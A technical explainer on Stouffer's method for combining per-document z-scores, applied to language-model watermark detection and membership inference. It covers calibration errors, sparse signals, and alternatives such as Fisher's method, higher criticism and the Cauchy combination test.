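# Stouffer's method for pooling per-document z-scores, and its false positives when only some contributors carry a signal

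## How Stouffer's method works and when its false-positive rate is right

Stouffer's method combines the results of many separate tests into one. The analyst adds the standardised scores (z-scores) from the tests, divides the sum by the square root of their number, and compares the result with the standard normal distribution. Meta-analysts have long used the method to pool studies of the same question. Language-model researchers now use it to pool scores from individual documents. Some test for a faint watermark, a statistical pattern that a text generator adds to its output using a secret key and that anyone with the key can test for. Others test whether a document was in a model's training data, which is called membership inference. A typical clue is that the model predicts the document slightly better than comparable unseen text. One document rarely provides enough evidence to settle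 either question, but pooling the scores from a few hundred might.

A positive result applies to the pool as a whole. It doesn't show which documents carry a signal or how many do, so a correct result can still lead someone to accuse the wrong author, or to announce that most of a collection is watermarked when only a handful of documents are. The stated false-positive rate also depends on how the scores are distributed when there is no signal. Departures from the assumed distribution that are far too small to notice in one score can decide the result when a thousand scores are added together.

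### Scores, p-values and the global null

Call any source of one score a contributor. Usually this is a document, though it can be an author, a study or a single token (the word fragment that language models read and write). For each contributor there is a null hypothesis, namely that it carries no signal. The z-score is the contributor's raw score $x_i$ minus its expected value under that hypothesis, divided by its standard deviation under that hypothesis:

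$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}_0[x_i]}{\mathrm{SD}_0[x_i]}$$

Suppose unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens match a secret pattern at an average of 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 107 matches then has a z-score of about 1.

The p-value of a z-score is the probability of a score at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. If the score follows the standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, its p-value is $1 - \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A z-score of 1.645, for example, has a p-value of 0.05. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, under the null hypothesis, the probability that it falls at or below any threshold $c$ is at most $c$. Rejecting whenever a valid p-value is at or below 0.05 therefore gives a false-positive rate (the probability of rejecting a true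 null hypothesis) of at most 5%.

These p-values should be one-sided, with only high scores counting as evidence. Zaykin (2011), in *Optimally weighted Z-test is a powerful method for combining probabilities*, explains that two-sided p-values discard the direction of each effect, so two studies with opposite results can reinforce each other. Take scores of +2.5 and −2.5. Their signed sum is zero, as it should be. Their two-sided p-values are both 0.012, and someone who converts those back into positive z-scores and pools them gets a combined p-value of about 0.0008. (That would still be a legitimate test of whether anything at all is going on in either study. It would be a bad test of whether both point to the same effect.)

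The pooled test's null hypothesis is the global null, under which no contributor in the pool carries the signal. Hemerik defines it as the intersection of the individual null hypotheses, so it is false if any one of them is false. This is why an analyst can sometimes reject the global null without being able to reject any individual hypothesis. Fang, Chang and Tseng (2022), in *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals*, write the alternative as a union, meaning that at least one contributor carries a signal. This alternative is weak because it doesn't specify which contributors carry a signal or how many do.

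### Adding the scores

The method is named after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, whose team surveyed American soldiers during the Second World War. *Accuracy Evaluation of the Unified P-Value from Combining Correlated P-Values* credits Stouffer and colleagues with the first use of the combined test, which appears in a footnote to the first volume of *The American Soldier* (1949). The team had asked men whether they would like to see a sister join the Women's Army Corps. Men in camps where the Corps already served disapproved slightly more often than men elsewhere: 53% against 49% among high school graduates and college men, 42% against 40% among those with some high school, and 34% against 28% among those with grade school only. The gap was not significant at the 5% level in the two better-educated groups, but all three gaps were in the same direction. The team therefore added the three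 critical ratios (each difference divided by its standard error, in effect a z-score) and divided the sum by the square root of 3. The result was 2.17, which is significant. Recalculating from the rounded percentages and sample sizes in the book gives ratios of roughly 1.3, 0.5 and 1.9, and a pooled value of 2.15.

For $n$ contributors the Stouffer Z is

$$Z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

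A later version gives some scores more weight than others. The square root in the unweighted version comes from the standard deviation of the sum. If the global null is true and the scores are independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their sum is also normal. Its mean is 0 because means add, and its variance is $n$ because the variances of independent variables add. The sum therefore has standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ makes $Z$ standard normal for any $n$. An analyst who rejects when $Z$ exceeds 1.645 will be wrong 5% of the time when nobody carries a signal.

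Now give every contributor a small signal that raises its average score to $\mu$. The sum grows by $n\mu$ and $Z$ by $\mu\sqrt{n}$, while the noise in $Z$ stays at 1. Take 25 scores of 0.5 each. Alone, a score of 0.5 has a p-value of 0.31, which nobody would report. Together they give

$$Z = \frac{25 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{25}} = 2.5, \qquad p = 0.006$$

Real scores would vary, but Stouffer's method depends only on their sum. The Bonferroni global test, by contrast, needs strong evidence from at least one contributor, because it rejects only if the smallest p-value is at most $0.05/n$. With 25 contributors that threshold is 0.002, and the smallest p-value in the example is 0.31, so it does not reject.

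Simulations agree with the algebra. Zaykin used weighted versions of the test to pool eight simulated studies of 10 to 1,280 observations. In 30,000 runs without an effect, these tests rejected the null hypothesis 1.0% of the time at a nominal 1% level and 4.9% of the time at a nominal 5% level. *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association* reports well-controlled false positives for pools of 2, 10, 30 and 100 null p-values. Both simulations used data generated to meet the method's assumptions, so they don't show whether any real set of scores meets them.

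### How the null distribution goes wrong

Null calibration means ensuring that scores without a signal have the distribution the test assumes. Departures from normality are usually the least serious problem because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent scores is close to normal even if the individual scores are somewhat skewed or lumpy. The far tails need more scores to become close to normal. Pooling does not similarly correct a wrong mean, a wrong spread or a hidden correlation.

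Start with the mean. Suppose that signal-free scores average $b$ instead of 0, perhaps because the reference texts that supplied the expected value differ a little from the texts under test. Each contributor adds $b$ to the sum, and $Z$ shifts by

$$\frac{nb}{\sqrt{n}} = b\sqrt{n}$$

A real signal grows in the same way, so $Z$ cannot distinguish the two. With $b = 0.1$, a tenth of a standard deviation, the shift is 1 at $n = 100$ and about 3.2 at $n = 1{,}000$. A test at the 5% level then raises a false alarm about 26% of the time in the smaller pool and 94% of the time in the larger one. To keep the false-positive rate near 6%, $b$ has to stay below about $0.1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.003 for a thousand contributors. Checking the mean with a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{n}$ takes about $100n$ independent reference scores, or 100,000 for that pool.

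Scores computed from counts can have an error in their mean for a less obvious reason. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) gives the normal null distribution for Stouffer's sum under the assumption that the p-values are continuous. A count takes only certain values, so its p-value does too, and a valid p-value of this kind tends to be too large. The corresponding z-scores average slightly below zero, which makes the pooled test cautious. This is tolerable unless someone reverses the direction of the test. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) criticises a screening method for suspect clinical trials because it subtracts each p-value from 1 before pooling, which makes it too likely to flag a trial. A single p-value of exactly 1 is also a problem in the unreversed test, because its z-score is minus infinity and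 forces the pooled p-value to 1 whatever the other contributors' scores are.

The error from a wrong spread, by contrast, neither grows nor averages out as $n$ increases. If signal-free scores are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, their sum has variance $ns^2$, so $Z$ has standard deviation $s$ at every $n$.

In real data, the standard deviation of z-scores from cases without an effect can be above or below the theoretical value of 1. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, looked at studies with hundreds or thousands of z-scores each, enough to show the shape of the null distribution. Efron fitted a normal curve to the central peak of each histogram, assuming that most scores near zero come from cases without an effect. The fitted standard deviation was 1.29 for 230 protein measurements in heart patients, 1.52 for test results from 3,748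 California high schools, and 0.75 for a gene study of HIV. If independent contributors had those spreads, a pooled test at the 5% level would give false positives about 10%, 14% and 1.4% of the time.

The inflation of the false-positive rate is much greater at stricter thresholds. With a spread of 1.29, a result that the analyst reports as one in a million would turn up about once in 9,000 signal-free pools. This matters because people quote very small pooled p-values when they want to leave no room for doubt. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that even a seemingly negligible error in the null can change later results a great deal, and uses a true spread of 0.95 as an illustration. The warning is fair for thousands of separate tests, where the results depend heavily on the tails. But for one pooled test at the 5% level, a spread of 0.95 gives a false-positive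 rate of 4.2%, a difference few analysts would care about.

Efron's cases also show that a bad null can be hard to detect. In a comparison of breast cancer patients with two different mutations, a standard procedure picked out 107 genes under the theoretical null and none under the fitted one. Efron shuffled the patients' labels, a common way to build a null distribution from the data, but the resulting curve was very close to the theoretical one and so did not expose the problem. Efron lists four possible reasons for a failed null: mathematical assumptions that do not hold, unobserved differences between the groups, dependence among the measurements behind each score, and correlation between the scores themselves.

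Correlation between scores is easy to overlook, because every score can look perfect on its own. *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* makes the distinction for p-values: each may be uniform between 0 and 1 without the set behaving like independent draws. If every pair of z-scores has the same correlation $\rho$, then the $n$ variances contribute $n$ to the variance of the sum and the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs contribute $\rho$ each. Dividing by $n$ gives

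$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the pooled score has a variance of about 11 and a standard deviation of 3.3, so the false-positive rate at a nominal 5% is about 31%. A correlation this small would not be visible in a plot of one contributor's scores against another's.

Such a correlation also arises easily. Zaykin gives a formula for the correlation between tests that compare different groups with the same control group. If the control group is 99 times as large as each tested group, the correlation is exactly 0.01. Scoring a thousand documents against the same 99 reference documents is roughly this situation, because anything accidentally unusual about the reference set affects every score. The correlation acts like an error in the mean that is drawn at random once and shared by the whole pool. Each score can be written as $\sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i$,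 with a common part $C$ and a private part $e_i$, all independent standard normal variables. At $\rho = 0.01$ the common part has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same size as the $b$ above. But $C$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the false-positive rate in very large pools climbs towards 50% rather than 100%.

The table gives the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test for one example of each error.

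| Contributors | Mean error 0.1 | Spread 1.29 | Correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 26% | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 10% | 31% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10% | 43% |

When pairs differ in their correlation, the average over all pairs takes the place of $\rho$, so positive and negative correlations can cancel in the sum. Zaykin's correction divides by the true standard deviation of the sum instead of $\sqrt{n}$. This works if the scores are jointly normal and the analyst knows the correlations, but the correlations are often unknown. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) lists Stouffer's method among those valid under independence and uses more conservative ones for general dependence. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) is part of an active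 literature on combination rules that tolerate dependence. The Bonferroni test tolerates any dependence, but as the example of the 25 scores showed, it cannot add up weak hints, which was the reason for pooling.

In clinical trials, this can affect people's reputations. If a trial assigned patients at random, the groups should differ in age, weight and so on only by chance, and some investigators pool the p-values for these baseline variables to look for trials that are suspiciously balanced or unbalanced. But baseline variables correlate with one another. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, simulated sets of 31 properly randomised trials and used two tests to check whether the p-values were uniform. These tests differ from Stouffer's method but rely on the same independence. With 17 normally distributed variables per trial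 and a correlation of 0.4, they raised false alarms 17% and 20% of the time at a nominal 5%. With 500 variables, the rates were 78% and 80%. At zero correlation, both stayed at 5%.

Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied Stouffer's method to 568 published trials. Pooled p-values fell in the outer 10% of the range for 26.2% of the trials. They take this as a sign of problems with randomisation, which may well explain some of it. But when they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all the variables in a trial, the share dropped to 17.1%, and at 0.8 to 9.2%, about what chance would produce. A correlation of 0.8 between every pair of baseline variables is hard to believe, so correlation probably doesn't account for the whole excess. Mistaking standard errors for standard deviations could account for some of the rest,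 about a fifth of the extreme trials. Extreme results were also more common in trials with more than seven variables (34.6% against 18.9%), but the pooled p-value alone can't be used to tell whether this reflects a small calibration error that accumulates or real irregularities that become easier to detect with more variables.

### Three errors that share a name

Stouffer's 5% false-positive rate applies only to rejecting the global null when no contributor carries a signal. People also use "false positive" for blaming a contributor who carries no signal and for claiming that a larger share of the pool carries one than the evidence supports, but the 5% rate doesn't cover those mistakes.

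Contributors without a signal do not inflate that 5%, provided that their scores are calibrated. Each such score adds 0 to the sum on average and 1 to its variance, which the $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator already accounts for. The 5% is calculated for a pool made up entirely of these scores. Larger pools would produce more false positives if the test picked the highest score without adjusting for the number searched, but Stouffer's test adds all the scores. Adding signal-free scores to a pool where others do carry a signal lowers power (the probability of rejecting when a signal is present), but a rejection there is correct however many contributors lack one, since the global null is false. Badly calibrated scores can inflate the false-positive rate, because each one adds its own small $b$.

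Blaming a particular contributor requires evidence about that contributor. In the example with 25 scores, the pooled p-value of 0.006 is evidence about the pool as a whole, and each member's own p-value is still 0.31. Hemerik distinguishes weak from strong control of the familywise error rate, which is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis among many hypotheses. Weak control limits this probability only when all the null hypotheses are true, while strong control limits it however many are false. An analyst needs strong control before accusing individuals. Suppose an analyst tests the global null at the 5% level and accuses every contributor whenever the test rejects. If nobody carries a signal, this happens only 5% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. But if one contributor carries a strong signal, the test will nearly always reject, and the analyst will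 then accuse all the others too.

Data can show that many contributors carry a signal while identifying only a few of them. In a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, Efron estimated that about 422, or 7%, differed between patients and healthy men. Only 51 had scores extreme enough that Efron put the chance of a false lead at 20% or less. The remaining several hundred were mixed in with many more genes that had similar scores but no effect. An investigator who concluded from a signal in the set that all 6,033 genes mattered would be wrong about 93% of them. That percentage is the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of named contributors that do not carry the signal, and a pooled p-value puts no limit on it.

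For a pool of a given size, $Z$ depends only on the total of the scores, so it can't show what share of contributors carry a signal. The 25 scores of 0.5 add up to 12.5. So do five scores of 2.5 and twenty zeros, or a single score of 12.5 and twenty-four zeros. All three pools have $Z = 2.5$ and $p = 0.006$, though the first looks like a weak signal in every contributor and the last like a strong signal in just one. A smaller p-value doesn't reveal the share either, since it may reflect more contributors with a signal, a stronger signal in the same few, or a bigger pool. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (Dowding and Haufe, 2017) describes the same limit in brain research, where each contributor is a person. The null hypothesis of Stouffer's test is that the effect is absent in every person, so rejecting it does not establish that the effect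 is typical of people in general.

To claim that more than $k$ contributors carry a signal, an analyst must reject the hypothesis that at most $k$ do. Statisticians call this hypothesis a partial-conjunction null, and the global null is the special case $k = 0$. For any larger $k$, the ordinary 1.645 threshold is wrong because a few strong contributors can push $Z$ past it almost every time while the hypothesis is still true.

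## A pool of one hundred documents in which only some carry a signal

Suppose an analyst pools $n$ documents, and a share $\varepsilon$ of them carry a signal that raises their average score to $\mu$. Call these documents carriers. The other scores average 0, and all the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The $\varepsilon n$ carriers add $\varepsilon n\mu$ to the sum, so

$$\mathrm{E}[Z] = \frac{\varepsilon n \mu}{\sqrt{n}} = \varepsilon\mu\sqrt{n}$$

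A test at the 5% level rejects when $Z$ exceeds 1.645, so its power is $\Phi(\varepsilon\mu\sqrt{n} - 1.645)$. For 80% power the expected $Z$ has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, which means

$$n = \frac{2.487^2}{(\varepsilon\mu)^2} \approx \frac{6.2}{(\varepsilon\mu)^2}$$

The share is squared in this formula, so if the share falls to a tenth, the pool must contain a hundred times as many documents. The table gives results for carriers that average one standard deviation above zero, a fairly strong signal for a single document.

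| Share that carries the signal | Expected Z, 100 documents | Power, 100 documents | Documents needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | nearly 100% | 7 |
| 50% | 5 | nearly 100% | 25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 80% | 99 |
| 10% | 1 | 26% | about 620 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 13% | about 2,470 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 6% | about 61,800 |

With ten carriers in a hundred, the test misses the signal 74% of the time, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the pool is clean. With one carrier, the power is barely above the 5% false-positive rate. Weaker signals require much larger pools. If the carriers' z-scores average 0.3 instead of 1, a pool with 10% carriers needs about 6,900 documents.

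### Empty documents and negative scores

The table holds the share of carriers fixed as the pool grows. When an analyst widens a search, though, the new documents often carry no signal, so the number of carriers stays the same. With $k$ carriers the expected $Z$ is $k\mu/\sqrt{n}$, which falls as $n$ rises. Ten carriers with $\mu = 1$ have an expected $Z$ of 3.2 on their own, which gives the test 94% power. Adding 30 documents with no signal halves the expected $Z$ to 1.6 and cuts the power to 47%. The power is 26% with 90 such documents and 9% with 990.

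Adding a document to a pool of $n$ raises the expected $Z$ only if the document's expected score is more than about half the pool's current average. This is because the document adds its expected score to the numerator of $Z$ but also increases the denominator by a factor of about $1 + 1/(2n)$. An analyst can safely leave out unpromising documents for reasons unrelated to their scores, such as a publication date before the watermark existed. Dropping documents because their scores were low changes the null distribution, so it requires a different threshold.

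Negative scores lower the pooled $Z$ more than scores near zero do. Four scores of 2 give $Z = 4$ and a p-value of 0.00003. Adding a fifth document with a score of −5, perhaps because of a scoring fault, lowers $Z$ to 1.34 and raises the p-value to 0.09. Many small negative errors can have the same effect. In the pool with ten carriers that average 1, if the other ninety documents average −0.1 instead of 0, they subtract 9 from the carriers' total of 10, and the expected $Z$ falls from 1 to 0.1.

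Whether scores should cancel depends on what a negative score means. *Karl Pearson's Meta-Analysis Revisited* (Owen, 2009) discusses an argument for cancellation, which is that if inbred animals are significantly larger than outbred ones in one study and significantly smaller in another, the two results should cancel. But Owen was screening genes for links with age in 16 mouse tissues, and a gene could plausibly become more active in some tissues and less active in others. Cancellation would then hide a real effect. With watermarks, an unmarked document should score near zero. A score of −5 is so improbable under the null hypothesis that it points to a problem with that document's score, and it is hardly evidence that the other four documents are unmarked.

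### The same hundred documents under other rules

Stouffer's method is one of many ways to test the global null. Another, the Bonferroni global test, uses only the smallest p-value. With 100 documents, it rejects the null if that p-value is at most 0.0005, which means a z-score of at least 3.29.

Fisher's method lies between the two. It adds the logarithms of the p-values,

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

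and compares $F$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. A signal-free document adds 2 to $F$ on average. A score of 2 adds 7.6 and a score of 5 adds 30, so high scores count for more than they do in a plain sum. Low scores can't cancel them, because no term is ever negative. For the five documents with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −5, Fisher's method gives a p-value of 0.0008, compared with Stouffer's 0.09.

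The next table compares the power of the three tests at the 5% level with 100 documents. The figures for Fisher's method use a normal approximation and may be off by about a percentage point.

| Signal | Stouffer | Fisher | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in every document | 91% | 86% | 13% |
| 2 in ten documents | 64% | 89% | 66% |
| 5 in one document | 13% | 40% | 96% |

With a signal of 0.3 in every document, few scores reach the Bonferroni threshold of 3.29, but the sum has an expected $Z$ of 3. With a signal of 5 in one document, the expected $Z$ is only 0.5, while that document's score passes the threshold about 96% of the time. The middle row is the most worrying for users of Stouffer's method. A tenth of the documents carry a fairly strong signal, which seems realistic, and Fisher's method detects it much more often than Stouffer's does.

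A theoretical argument also favors Fisher's method. Fang and colleagues compare how fast the pooled p-value shrinks when the number of p-values is fixed and the sample behind each one grows, which for documents would mean longer texts. Fisher's method achieves the fastest possible rate, but Stouffer's method and the smallest p-value do not. When a share $\varepsilon$ of the documents carry equally strong signals, the exponential rate for Stouffer's method is $\varepsilon$ times the rate for Fisher's. In this limit, at a 10% share, Stouffer's method would need documents ten times as long to match Fisher's method. However, the limit describes extremely small p-values, and Fang and colleagues note that Fisher's method can perform poorly in practice when, say, only two of ten p-values carry a signal. Variants that leave out the larger p-values were designed for that situation.

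Higher criticism counts how many p-values are small instead of adding anything up. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, trace the idea to a story in the statistician John Tukey's class notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to turn the excess over chance into a z-score. If 12 of 100 documents have p-values of at most 0.05, where chance would give 5, this score is

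$$\frac{\sqrt{100}\,(0.12 - 0.05)}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 3.2$$

Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every possible threshold and keep the largest value. If $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value, the statistic is

$$HC = \max_{i \le \alpha_0 n} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1 - p_{(i)}\right)}}$$

where $\alpha_0$ limits the search to the smaller p-values, for example to the lower half. The maximum no longer follows a standard normal distribution, so the analyst has to find the threshold by simulation. It is also quite sensitive to the smallest p-value. A single p-value of 0.0001 among 100 gives a score of 9.9, and about 1% of signal-free pools contain one at least that small. Donoho and Jin therefore suggest a version that ignores p-values below $1/n$, which they found valuable in samples of moderate size.

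A fifth rule, the Cauchy combination test, addresses the correlation between scores. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, convert each p-value into a variable with a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and take the average:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tan\left[(0.5 - p_i)\pi\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

For a small p-value, the tangent is roughly $1/(\pi p_i)$, so the few smallest p-values dominate the average. If one of them is far smaller than the rest, the pooled p-value is close to $n$ times that one, as in the Bonferroni test. For a signal of 5 in one document out of 100, the Cauchy test has about the same power as Bonferroni, 96%. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under some regularity conditions, the Cauchy test is at least as powerful as a test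 based on the smallest p-value as the number of p-values goes to infinity.

The heavy tails are useful because correlation hardly affects them. Liu and Xie proved that if each pair of scores is jointly normal, the false-positive rate approaches the nominal rate as the threshold gets stricter, whatever the correlation matrix. Their test took about ten seconds to analyze 15,279 genes for links with Crohn's disease. Three competing tests, which required random shuffling of the data to account for correlation, took nearly 12 days.

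The drawback is that the Cauchy test can't add up weak evidence. If all the p-values are equal, the average of their tangents equals each tangent, so the combined p-value is the same as the individual ones. Twenty-five scores of 0.5 have a Stouffer p-value of 0.006, but their Cauchy p-value is 0.31, the same as for one document. For five scores of 2.5 and twenty zeros, which have the same Stouffer Z, the Cauchy p-value is 0.03. In Liu and Xie's simulations with 20 to 60 scores, of which 5% to 20% carried a signal, the Cauchy test retained its power well across different correlations. However, they compared it only with other tests designed for sparse signals, not with Stouffer's or Fisher's method.

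### Why no rule wins everywhere

Owen cites Allan Birnbaum's 1954 proof that no single way of combining independent p-values is best. Birnbaum showed that every rule that would still reject the global null if some of the p-values were smaller is optimal against some alternative, so calling a rule optimal means little without naming the alternative. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, rewrite the standard rules as likelihood-ratio tests, which gives analysts some guidance about when each one is powerful.

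The same approach works for the pool of documents. If the analyst knew $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$, and each document independently had probability $\varepsilon$ of being a carrier, the most powerful test would add up

$$\ln\left(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon\, e^{\mu z_i - \mu^2/2}\right)$$

over all the documents. With $\varepsilon = 1$ this is $\mu z_i - \mu^2/2$, a straight line in the score, and the test is Stouffer's. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\mu = 5$, the curve is almost flat for ordinary scores and then climbs steeply. A score of 3 contributes 0.1 and a score of 5 contributes 7.9. The best test in that case ignores nearly everything except the extreme scores, much like Bonferroni. An analyst who doesn't know the share can't know which curve to use.

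In Owen's power calculations, Stouffer's method was best only when all or nearly all of the pooled test statistics carried a real effect. The calculations cover pools of 16 statistics at the 1% level, with between 1 and 16 real effects of equal size, and use versions of the tests that allow for an effect in either direction. For somewhat smaller shares of real effects, a method of Karl Pearson's that applies Fisher's test in each direction did better, and for the smallest shares a likelihood-ratio test was best. When one of the effects had the opposite sign, Stouffer's method lost the most power. In simulations based on the mouse data, with 3 to 7 real effects among 9 or 16 tissues, Fisher-type tests consistently outperformed Stouffer-type ones.

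Running several tests and reporting only the smallest p-value inflates the false-positive rate, which could reach 15% with three tests at the 5% level. An analyst can instead split the 5% between tests in advance, which loses surprisingly little power. Running Stouffer and Bonferroni at 2.5% each, and rejecting if either does, keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%. The power is still at least 85% for a signal of 0.3 in all 100 documents and about 94% for a signal of 5 in one. When it is unclear whether a signal is widespread or confined to a few documents, this seems like a better default than Stouffer's method alone.

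### When carriers number fewer than the square root of the pool

For any fixed share, however small, Stouffer's method eventually detects the signal if the pool is large enough. Donoho and Jin studied a harder problem, in which the share shrinks as the pool grows. They set

$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2 r \ln n}$$

with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1 and $r$ between 0 and 1. The expected number of carriers is $n^{1-\beta}$. At $\beta = 1/2$ this is the square root of the pool: 10 carriers in 100 documents, 100 in 10,000, or 1,000 in a million. A larger $\beta$ means fewer carriers. The choice of $\mu$ keeps a typical carrier below $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is roughly where the highest signal-free scores lie, so carriers don't stand out individually.

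The expected Stouffer Z is then

$$\varepsilon\mu\sqrt{n} = n^{1/2 - \beta}\sqrt{2 r \ln n}$$

When $\beta$ exceeds 1/2, the first factor shrinks faster than the second grows, and the expected $Z$ goes to zero. The random variation in the sum is then much larger than the carriers' contribution. Donoho and Jin proved that Fisher's method fails in the same range, even though it gives extra weight to high scores.

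Some tests can still succeed, as long as the signal is above a detection boundary:

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

If $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$, the likelihood-ratio test separates the two hypotheses perfectly in the limit, but the analyst must know $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ to use it. If $r$ is below this boundary, every test fails, meaning that its false-positive rate and miss rate add up to 1 in the limit. Donoho and Jin's main result is that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary even if the analyst knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $\mu$. The Bonferroni test needs $r$ above $(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ for every $\beta$, so it is as good as higher criticism for very sparse signals ($\beta \geq 3/4$) but worse for moderately sparse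 ones. Liu and Xie show that the Cauchy test also reaches the boundary in the very sparse range.

To get a sense of the scale, take a million documents and $\beta = 0.6$, which gives about 251 carriers. The boundary is at $\mu = 1.66$ for higher criticism and $\mu = 1.93$ for Bonferroni. At $\mu = 1.93$ the expected Stouffer Z is only 0.49, and for 80% power the carriers would have to average 9.9. (The boundaries describe what happens as $n$ goes to infinity, so passing one doesn't guarantee good power in a pool of a million.)

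Donoho and Jin simulated a million standard normal scores, calculated higher criticism, replaced 1,000 of the scores with ones averaging 2.04, and calculated it again. They repeated this 100 times. This is the edge case $\beta = 1/2$, where the sum still has some power. The expected $Z$ is 2.04, which gives 65% power at the 5% level, against 42% for Bonferroni. Higher criticism can use a less extreme threshold than Bonferroni's. A signal-free pool would have about 23 scores above 4.07, roughly twice the carriers' average. The carriers add about 21 more, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. A weak, sparse signal is easiest to detect well above the carriers' average, because signal-free scores become rare there faster than carriers do.

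The simulations also showed that unusually large values of higher criticism in signal-free pools came mostly from the smallest p-value, which supports the modified version. At $\beta = 1/2$ and $r = 0.05$, which is above the boundary, Donoho and Jin put the expected excess at 1.64 for a million scores and 2.29 for ten billion. The typical size of higher criticism without any signal is about 2.29 and 2.50 respectively, so even ten billion scores would be too few for the theory to apply. Donoho and Jin themselves ask whether the theory describes practice in small samples. For a pool of a few hundred documents, it is more useful for choosing which tests to try than for predicting their power.

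Heard (2021), in *Standardized Partial Sums and Products of p-Values*, reached a similar view by simulation, with $\beta = 2/3$ and $r$ well above the boundary. The methods differed little in small pools, and the advantage of higher criticism over Fisher's method became apparent only when the pool reached a million p-values. Heard's own statistic beat both. It adds the logarithms of the $k$ smallest p-values, standardises the total, and uses whichever $k$ gives the strongest result. Higher criticism counts the p-values below a threshold but does not use how far below it they are. On real log-in data for 1,051 computer users, higher criticism did slightly worse than Fisher's method, scoring 0.679 against 0.694 on a measure of performance at small p-values. The best version of Heard's statistic scored 0.733.

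The same problem arises within a single document when the contributors are tokens. If a person edits a watermarked text, only some of its tokens still carry the watermark. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) reports that detectors that add up token scores can lose much of their efficiency on such text. It proposes a test that compares the distribution of the scores with the null distribution and doesn't require knowing what share of the watermark survived.

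How much a sum loses depends on the watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, let the surviving share shrink as $n^{-a}$ in a text of $n$ tokens. They also let the model's uncertainty about the next token shrink as $n^{-q}$, because a nearly certain token leaves little room for a watermark. For the Gumbel-max watermark, in which the secret key completely determines each token, the best tests work as long as $2a + q < 1$, but a sum works only if $a + q < 1/2$. With 10,000 tokens and $q = 0.2$, and ignoring constants, the best test could detect the watermark with a surviving share of about 2.5%, while a sum would need about 6.3%. For textGrain, a newer watermark that leaves part of the choice to chance, no test works beyond $a + q = 1/2$ in the basic version. By this measure the sum is as good as any other test, but only because the watermark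 is harder for every test to detect.

### A product of p-values is not a p-value

Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, which is equivalent to multiplying the p-values. The sum must then be compared with a chi-squared distribution, because the product alone is far too small to use as a p-value. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, give the example of a nurse who works on 100 hospital wards and has a p-value of about 0.5 on each. The product is about 1 in $10^{30}$, although nothing unusual has happened.

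For two independent p-values, each uniform between 0 and 1, the product can be at most $c$ in two ways. Either $p_1$ is at most $c$, which has probability $c$, or $p_1$ is larger and $p_2$ is at most $c/p_1$. Together these give

$$P(p_1 p_2 \le c) = c + \int_c^1 \frac{c}{x}\,dx = c\,(1 - \ln c)$$

With $c = 0.05$ this is 0.20, so treating the product of two p-values as a p-value gives a false-positive rate of 20% instead of 5%. With three p-values the rate is 42%. The correct 5% thresholds for the product are 0.0087 for two p-values and 0.0018 for three. Multiplying by another p-value never makes the product larger, so even irrelevant evidence makes the result look stronger.

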